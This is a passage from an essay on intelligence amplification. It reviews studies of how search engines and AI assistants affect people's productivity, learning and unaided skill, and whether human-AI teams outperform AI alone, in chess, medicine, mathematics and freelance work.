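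The tests also leave out what Engelbart wanted to measure. Examiners want to know what each person can do alone, so they don't let people search for the answers. Someone who can do far more with a phone than he once could will get the same score as before. The PhD in Vinge's example would have to take the test without the workstation. To measure IA across a population, researchers would have to give difficult problems to a representative sample, let half the participants use their own devices, and repeat the test every few years. Neither the conscript tests nor the OECD survey was designed to do that.

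### How large the amplification was

Without such a survey, it is still possible to make a rough estimate from Licklider's finding that preparation took up about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time. Suppose a search engine had cut all of that preparation to a third, about the saving that Chen and colleagues found for search-engine questions. The time he needed for a piece of work would then have fallen to:

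15% + (85% ÷ 3) ≈ 43% of the original

He could have done about 2.3 times as much in the same hours. Even if he had found every fact instantly, the remaining 15 per cent of his time would have limited him to a little under seven times as much. The estimate rests on one man's record, and it overstates the gain from search engines because only part of his preparation was finding information. Most people spend much less of the day looking things up.

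Doubling output would be a large gain for any researcher, though perhaps no more than Licklider could have had from a couple of good assistants. The gain would come from reaching the same thoughts sooner. *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement* points out that people who call the Internet an enhancement often treat information as if it were knowledge, and the experiments support the distinction. Ward's participants answered more questions with Google but did no better without it. Unaided thinking improved most clearly when Castelo's participants gave up mobile Internet.

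Search engines and phones have therefore amplified people's access to facts by a factor of perhaps two or three, but have done little to improve how people think with those facts. That thinking took up the remaining 15 per cent of Licklider's working time, and it limits what faster searching can add. AI assistants do some of this thinking for their users, so they might raise the limit.

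## What AI assistants add to people's work and learning

To find out how much AI assistants help people think, researchers have to measure how well people do both with the assistant and afterwards without it, because the same tool can improve people's performance while they use it and worsen it once they stop.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The trial followed 16 programmers doing their normal work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, task by task, whether to allow AI. Tasks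 took 19 per cent longer when they allowed it, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. The team also asked economists and machine-learning researchers, whose forecasts of 39 and 38 per cent were even less accurate.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing requests, waiting for the output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They lost the most time on the jobs they knew best. Their projects averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from these results, and thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or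 unfamiliar code.

Other trials had found that AI did speed people up. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. An earlier trial of GitHub's Copilot found that it cut the time by 56 per cent, but its participants were writing a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues pointed out that this task is unlike most programming and probably close to examples the AI had seen in training.

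METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out many steps by themselves. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time by 18 per cent for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for 47 new ones. Both margins of error include zero. METR called the results unreliable because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some jobs from the trial for this reason. One said they avoided any job that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the jobs on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger.

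A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI reduced the time programmers took on tasks by 6 per cent overall, and by 25 per cent for the programmer it appeared to help most.

People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would cut the time for a job by two-thirds. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap, because people with a fast tool take on jobs that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the trouble. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive data dashboard that would once have taken weeks but doesn't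 matter much to the project. Some of David Holz's personal coding projects over Christmas may have been of this kind.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR e-mailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. AI probably now makes experienced programmers faster, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

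### Novices and experts

Three earlier studies found clearer gains in other office work. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks, and those who had ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time and got higher marks from independent graders. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that management consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) found that call-centre workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average after their employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies to customers.

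Dell'Acqua and colleagues also set a problem they chose because GPT-4 would mislead people about it. Consultants who used GPT-4 were less likely to solve it correctly than those who worked without it. The consultants couldn't easily tell this kind of task from the others.

Novices gained more than experts in call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing, according to the research Shen and Tamkin (2026) reviewed in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In the call centre, the best and most experienced workers gained little. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors thought the assistant was passing on the habits of the best workers, who had nothing to learn from it. METR's first trial fits this explanation, since its programmers had more knowledge of their projects than the AI had.

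Shen and Tamkin cite an exception to this pattern, a trial that gave small business owners in Kenya advice from GPT-4. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, while those who were doing badly did worse. Perhaps the stronger owners could tell good advice from bad, whereas a call-centre worker only had to decide whether a suggested reply suited the customer. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review on the aleximas Substack, reports that better-paid office workers use AI most, often for tasks that require more education, though this doesn't show who gains most from it. The review found no convincing sign of the gains in national productivity statistics.

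Helping novices do nearly as well as experts is augmentation, and it may be very valuable to employers and customers. But it is weak evidence of progress towards superhuman intelligence, because human experts already perform at that level. To support Vinge's forecast, a trial would have to show large gains among the most capable people, on problems they couldn't otherwise solve. The studies of office work mostly tested ordinary tasks that people could already do.

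### Better practice, worse exams

The clearest evidence that aided and unaided performance can diverge comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which followed teachers' guidance and gave hints but not answers. All the pupils later took an exam without AI.

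GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss. If the textbook group's average is set at 100 for each test, the results look like this:

| Help during practice | Practice score, with that help | Exam score, with no AI |
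|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

GPT Base raised pupils' scores in mathematics practice by about half but lowered their scores on an exam covering the same topics. The exam scores fell because pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting through the practice problems without doing the thinking they were meant to practise.

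Pupils who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook. Holding back the answers prevented the harm, but almost none of the gain carried over to work the pupils did without the tutor.

### Asking for explanations and asking for answers

Shen and Tamkin looked for the same effect in adults learning on the job. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used, and gave half of them an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower. It was not significantly faster on average. However, everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

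The widest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think that is how they learned. Debugging is also the skill programmers most need to catch an AI's mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
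|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

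People who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions scored more than twice as high as those who only pasted the code in, and took less than five minutes longer. But the first group had only two people. Participants also chose how to work, so the more curious or able may have both asked more questions and learned more.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* used the trial to distinguish deskilling, in which experts get worse through lack of practice, from "never-skilling", in which novices never become good. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years and only the library was new to them, though *Never-skilling* called them mostly junior. The trial therefore shows that experienced people can also fail to learn something new when AI does it for them, but not what happens to someone who learns to program with AI from the start.

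Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports similar results from a larger set of experiments, with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, then did worse and gave up more readily without it. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such trials, reports a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations in unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

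In other conditions, AI has helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and part of the advantage remained a week later. Some of the initial difference may reflect cheating, since students who had been using AI were more likely to break the rules of that test. The lasting gains were mostly among students who had used AI to explain concepts. Those who had mainly used it to draft their essays wrote better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they had to write without it.

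The students with AI learned more than the others but did not rate their own knowledge any higher. By contrast, Ward had found that people who used Google became more confident in their memories without remembering any more.

### What 52 studies can support

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026), a review for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, brought together much of this research. Of the 1,686 papers the hub had collected, only 52 met the reviewers' standard for evidence of cause and effect. The share is low partly because many of the papers only described how people use AI and did not set out to test its effects. But even among 201 recent papers that compared groups in a suitable way, only 32 met the standard.

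The review found that students were more likely to learn when AI helped them understand new material than when it produced work for them. Neither use helped consistently. Reporting on it for Education Week, Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, noted that almost every promising use came with caveats. Two of the largest trials illustrate the range:

- In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils worked in pairs with Google's Gemini for eight weeks, in lessons that their teachers planned around it. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons.
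- In the United States, nearly 7,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 practised mathematics on a computer, some of them with an AI tutor. The tutor slowed their practice, and they did no better overall on a later test.

Walker and colleagues also include evidence from outside the laboratory. After the release of ChatGPT, older students on an American mathematics platform began to spend less time on problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which they couldn't. In supervised tests, their odds of getting the first kind right fell by about a quarter relative to the second. The evidence is indirect because nobody assigned these students to use AI, but comparing two kinds of problem on the same platform makes general causes such as the pandemic a less likely explanation.

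In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 55 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The study is one of the most widely reported in the collection and one of the smallest, with about 18 people in each group. Afterwards, about 15 people in the ChatGPT group (83 per cent) could not quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with about two (11 per cent) in each of the other groups. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but it mostly shows that people don't remember sentences they didn't write. To find out whether their writing had suffered, the researchers later had some of the ChatGPT users write without it. Only 18 people in all came back for that session, too few to settle whether using ChatGPT does lasting harm.

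More favourable summaries of the field deserve equal suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) described an audit of 39 studies that had pooled the research on AI in education. All of them had reached positive conclusions, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. If the original trials tested students while they still had the AI, the scores measure the tool as well as the student, and pooling the results doesn't correct this.

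### Skills that people already have

Students who use AI may fail to learn a skill because they skip the practice, and experts may lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence on experts comes from Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. Four centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28 per cent of patients before the system was introduced and about 22 per cent afterwards.

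These were experienced doctors, and the drop is large enough to matter to patients. But the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of it. The system also differs from an AI assistant because it recognises images and does not converse. The study is still evidence that experts can come to rely on a machine instead of their own attention.

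In the call-centre study, by contrast, workers apparently learned from the software's suggestions. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors checked how people worked when the software broke down, and those who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before it was introduced. They may have learned because they read each suggestion and decided whether to send it. A doctor who waits for a box to appear on the screen gets much less instruction.

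### Results from older models

Nearly all these findings come from AI models that newer ones have surpassed. METR's first trial used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the Turkish school used GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and Noy and Zhang's participants used the original ChatGPT. Even METR's second trial tested tools from late 2025.

The results measured while people were using AI are the most out of date. Checking the model's work was one of the main things that slowed METR's programmers, and a model that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking. Their 19 per cent slowdown was measured in early 2025 and may not hold for newer models. The finding that they misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points is much firmer, because the error was in their own judgement, which a better model won't necessarily correct.

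Losses in learning are likely to last longer, because they arise when people skip the work, and better models make that easier. Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study, because people at least thought about the task while writing questions to the assistant. But better models may also explain things better. In one trial in the Stanford review, 199 American college students practised with GPT-5. Those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints to work through. The Turkish results would suggest nearly the opposite, so getting an explanation may matter more than whether the program withholds the answer.

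### Taking away the pencil

People who believe that AI assistants amplify intelligence can object to all the tests taken without AI. Engelbart counted people and their tools as one system, and nobody judges writers by how well they work without a pencil. If a programmer will always have AI, a quiz without it measures a skill that no employer needs.

The figures from Turkey allow a rough test of this reply. Suppose that a pupil who learned with GPT Base has it for a share *p* of later problems and scores 148 on those, but scores 83 on the rest. That pupil does as well as one who never used AI when:

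148*p* + 83(1 − *p*) = 100, so *p* ≈ 0.26

On these assumptions, the pupil does better overall as long as the tool is available for a little more than a quarter of the work. The calculation treats practice and exam scores as interchangeable, which isn't quite right, but it shows that people who are rarely without the tool can gain overall even if they lose some unaided skill.

The reply therefore holds when people need a skill only for its results and the tool is reliable and nearly always available. Most adults, for example, have lost little by forgetting how to do long division. The reply fails if the tool is often unavailable, as it was in some of the Polish examinations, or if people need the skill to learn another one. A pupil who has not learned algebra will struggle to follow an AI's explanation of calculus, however many times the AI repeats it.

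Unlike a pencil, an AI assistant suggests sentences, diagnoses and programs, and the person who approves them needs much of the skill it would take to produce them. When the person is there to catch the assistant's mistakes, how well the two do together therefore depends partly on the person's unaided ability.

Lost skill can also make a tool look better than it is. One of the researchers on METR's first trial said, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that long experience with AI might make people worse at programming without it, which would raise the measured benefit even if the AI had not improved. If a job takes a programmer ten hours alone and eight with AI, the saving is 20 per cent. If the programmer then gets out of practice and needs 12 hours alone, the saving rises to 33 per cent, even though the job still takes eight hours with AI. To avoid this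 error, researchers would need to know how fast people worked before they began using AI. METR's difficulty in finding programmers who will work without AI suggests that this will become harder to establish.

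## Whether people still add anything to what AI does alone

A search engine cannot write an essay or diagnose a patient by itself, so anything a person achieves with one is partly the person's own work. AI assistants can often do the whole job. If an assistant would have produced the same result without the user's help, the user has received a good answer, but the tool has not amplified the user's intelligence. Even a superhuman result would then be a success for artificial intelligence, not intelligence amplification. Most trials of AI at work and in schools compare people who have AI with people who don't. To find out what the person contributes, researchers also have to test the AI alone.

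### Scoring the pair against each partner

A gain over the person's unaided performance is augmentation. Synergy also requires the two together to do better than the tool alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of research on chess, express both as subtractions:

Augmentation = score together − score of the person alone

Synergy = score together − score of whichever partner does better alone

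The following scores are made up. The person alone always scores 60, and the person and AI together always score 80. Only the score for the AI alone changes.

| AI alone | Person alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 80 | +20 | +20 |
| 80 | 60 | 80 | +20 | 0 |
| 90 | 60 | 80 | +20 | −10 |

Suppose a person scores 60 alone and 80 with an AI's help. The person gains 20 points however well the AI scores alone, and would probably feel equally well served in each case. If the AI scores 50 alone, the pair does better than either could separately. If it scores 80, the person adds nothing, and if it scores 90, the person's involvement lowers the score by ten points. As the AI improves, its user can therefore go from improving the result to making it worse without noticing any difference.

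All three cases are augmentation in Engelbart's sense. Vinge's forecast is more demanding, because a superhuman result counts as intelligence amplification only if the person is part of the reason for it.

### Chess teams from León to New Hampshire

In 1993 Vinge proposed chess teams of a person and a computer, hoping for synergy, with the person using the program's power "to get something even better". He thought letting these teams into tournaments could help research on intelligence amplification as much as letting computers in had helped AI.

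The American computer scientist Fred Brooks expressed the same hope as a bet the next year. According to Mind Matters' *Can Big Data Beat the Humans Who Compile It?*, Brooks held that at any given level of technology, a person with an intelligence-amplifying system could beat an AI system. He expected a computer to defeat the world chess champion one day. He then wanted to see a rematch in which the champion had a good chess tool, and he would bet on the champion.

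IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM declined a rematch. In 1998, Kasparov tried his own idea of "Advanced Chess" in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each had a computer beside the board. According to *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, they played six games, with an hour per player in each, and had agreed to consult a database of past games in only two.

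In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled that when he played with a computer's help, he no longer had to worry about blunders and could concentrate on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but with them the two drew 3–3, because Topalov's machine could calculate as well as Kasparov's. The Independent called the match "an utterly futile exercise" and said the only decent chess came in the play-off, which was too fast for either man to use his laptop. But computers didn't always make the players equal. The Independent reported that Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format a year later.

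León could not settle Brooks's bet, because both sides had a person and a computer. The website Playchess held a better test in 2005, a "freestyle" tournament open to people, programs and any combination of the two. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, went out before the quarter-finals, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. When four entrants were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was "a GM armed with a computer", GM being short for grandmaster, the game's highest title.

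Four days later, two amateurs from New Hampshire won. In the final, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, playing as ZackS with three ordinary computers, beat a Russian grandmaster who had a strong colleague and his own computers by 2½ to 1½. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) noted that some grandmasters in the event had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about one point in 300 games. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the pair, which he denied.

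The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer promising moves, from their own experience or from what the chess programs agreed on. Each of them explored different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two main programs, knowing which kinds of position each tended to misjudge. They had also prepared openings thoroughly, and Stephen had tested the one they used in the decisive game in hundreds of online games. In that game, almost every program recommended a quiet pawn move, but they moved their queen instead because it would force their opponent to reposition his queen before advancing in the centre.

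Cramton and Stephen contributed the power of selection, which Ashby had equated with intellect. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" could beat both a strong computer and a strong player who used a machine less well. One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule. A fourth program that only compared the engines' choices might have done some of the selecting, but nobody entered one.

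### How the engines caught up

The organisers held eight freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that the winner was always a "centaur", a team of human and machine in which the human made the final decisions, even though programs alone were already better than any human. So for a few years people using external tools played the best chess in the world, and Vinge's hope for mixed teams came true in this one game.

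Mixed teams' lead over computers playing alone was already narrowing. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first among 112 entrants in the main event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the machine then came only sixth in the ten-player final, which Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master. Mind Matters reports that a program called Zor won a freestyle event in 2017, and that a commentator declared the following year that computers were now superior to mixed teams. By that account, Brooks's bet would have held for about twenty years before failing.

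Correspondence chess offers a longer record. Players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. Before engines were useful, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th with four wins and 12 draws, and The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 per cent of the games in that final were drawn. Ljubicic said success depended on having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent".

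Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship with only two more wins than losses, and he admits that one of his wins came from a clerical error. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how he used to beat opponents by finding strong moves that engines had overlooked. In one game, an engine preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw, and Edwards found a different rook move that won. Engines based on neural networks no longer have most of these weaknesses, and strong tournaments now regularly end without any wins. Edwards's remaining hope was slow manoeuvring over dozens of moves. In one game in the final, he spent 37 moves getting an opponent to advance one pawn, but the game was drawn.

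Draws between people using chess engines don't by themselves prove that the people contribute nothing. Chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case even a person who improved slightly on the engine would seldom win. But if two people with similar engines can no longer beat each other, neither is adding much that affects the result.

Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the change as a moving boundary, citing tournament evidence that once strong chess engines were available, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well and skill at choosing and tuning the engines began to matter. When an engine is much better than a person at picking moves, a person who overrules it is much more likely to make the move worse than better. That person may still help by deciding which program to run or what to use it for.

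Shoresh and Loewenstein investigated how much a weaker partner can still offer. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players of about club-expert strength, with Leela, an engine that taught itself by playing against itself. Whenever the two preferred different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against a third engine, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, the average scores were:

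| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A manager trained only on which partner's choices led to better results | 0.54 |
| A manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The team played better than either partner alone, although neither had improved. Making the managing chess engine much stronger hardly helped, apparently because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Knowledge of the partners' habits helped more than chess skill, and Cramton and Stephen believed the same about working with their engines.

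The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions. The trained manager and the chess engine both still achieved synergy when the gap between the partners was modest, but neither did when it was larger. The manager that could look ahead still found moves on which Maia was right and Leela was wrong, but no player could use its method in a real game because it knew exactly how the opponent would reply. Maia could still improve the team's play, but on so few moves that the team could no longer tell which ones they were.

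### What happens outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in much more varied work. It combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

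The average conceals a sharp division. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both outcomes with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
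| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. Showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference.

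The review's results were more hopeful for tasks that involve creating something, such as a text or an image. In these, the pair came out ahead by 0.19 on average, although the margin of error included zero. Only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and only three experiments assigned each partner a specified part of the work in advance. The review also left out tasks that a person or an AI could not attempt alone, where a partnership might matter most. Nearly all the AI in these experiments is weaker than today's, so there are probably now more tasks in which the AI is better and adding a person lowers the score.

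Some newer evidence supports synergy in creative work. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* reports that groups containing both people and AI did better at guessing a hidden word than groups of only people or only AI. Players saw the best guess from earlier players and earned points for guesses close to the word in meaning. Guessing a word is a small task, but the result at least shows that synergy is possible with recent AI.

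### Doctors, patients and GPT-4

In one medical study, doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors had only their usual resources, such as medical databases and Google, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

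By these medians, doctors scored two points higher with GPT-4 than without it, but 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first guess or rejected correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

The result for "GPT-4 alone" also relied on some human work. Researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, and clinicians had chosen and summarised the facts of each case. A doctor with a real patient has to find out those facts by asking questions and ordering tests. Goh and colleagues ran GPT-4 only three times on the cases and warned against using it without a doctor's supervision.

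The same group of hospitals ran a companion trial on what to do for patients, where there is often no single right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that, among 92 doctors, those who used GPT-4 scored about six percentage points higher than those who did not. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so it helped the doctors, but they did not improve on what it did alone. This matches the case in the made-up table above where the AI scores 80.

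People without medical training did worse still. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of about 1,300 people in Britain one of ten medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and decide whether to seek help. Given the full scenarios, three language models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models named one in only about a third of cases, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Some of those using the models left important symptoms out of their messages, and others failed to pick out the right suggestion when the model made it.

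Bean and colleagues used models that were old by publication, and a newer assistant might ask more questions before answering. Still, their results show why we can't predict what users will achieve from an AI's exam score. The models had most of the necessary medical knowledge, but their users got almost no benefit from it.

### Proofs that people mostly check

In mathematics and computer science, AI now does so much of the work that some researchers describe their own part as checking. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight (length, for example) that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had been looking for such an algorithm for decades.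 The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quoted the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified the result, simplified it and made it clearer.

That work is valuable because a proof with a hidden mistake is useless, and other researchers can build more easily on an argument they can follow. But checking an idea is different from having it, and anyone who credits this algorithm to amplified human intelligence has to explain what the humans would have lost by only reading the answer. Checking may also stop being a human job, since programs called proof checkers can already confirm every step of an argument written in a suitable formal language.

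An attack on the HAWK signature scheme is harder to classify. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

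The result looks like augmentation, because one researcher with an external tool found in days what a community of specialists had missed for two years. But the researcher may have contributed little to the model's success. Testing this would mean giving the same problem to the researcher and the model separately. Such comparisons are rare because there is no reason to search again for an attack that has already been found.

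### Work that AI still can't do alone

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a proof either works or it doesn't. Most paid work has no such test. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

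Fable 5.2 therefore fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. That rules out full replacement for now, but it isn't evidence of synergy, because the index doesn't test a professional working with Fable. The experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors reviewed suggest that synergy is likely on the projects where the professional is better, since people who are good at a job can usually tell which of the AI's suggestions to keep. The increase from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months suggests that such projects are quickly becoming fewer.

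Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

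The models' weaknesses in research were mostly weaknesses of judgement. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so they badly needed someone else to choose between drafts, much as Cramton and Stephen chose between engines. Epoch's employees were well placed to do this because they could still do the work better than the models. The doctors in Goh's trial could also choose, but GPT-4 was already better at the cases than they were.

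People would still decide what work is worth doing even if AI became better at every part of it. David Brin gives this role to the organic brain in his idea of a "neo-neocortex". On that view, a person who only sets the aim is still half of an amplified mind. But setting the aim does not make a person better at the work, even if the result is good, just as a client does not become a better architect by telling one what kind of house to build.

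## Whether the tools sped up research and invention

Vinge expected amplified minds to invent better ways of amplifying minds, at shorter and shorter intervals. A search engine contributes to that process when it helps an engineer design a faster chip, but not when it only answers an everyday question. Whether his forecast has been fulfilled therefore depends on how much the tools have helped the people who make tools, and on whether research as a whole has sped up.

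### Engelbart's bootstrapping

In his 1962 report, Engelbart recommended that researchers first build tools to help them develop tools, then use each version to build the next. He called this bootstrapping. His team used its own system to write and organise the software for later versions.

He later argued that organisations put too little effort into improving how they improve. For example, a car maker that found a better way to redesign assembly lines would speed up every later redesign, rather than gaining only once from redesigning a single line.

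### Why Engelbart's team did not run away

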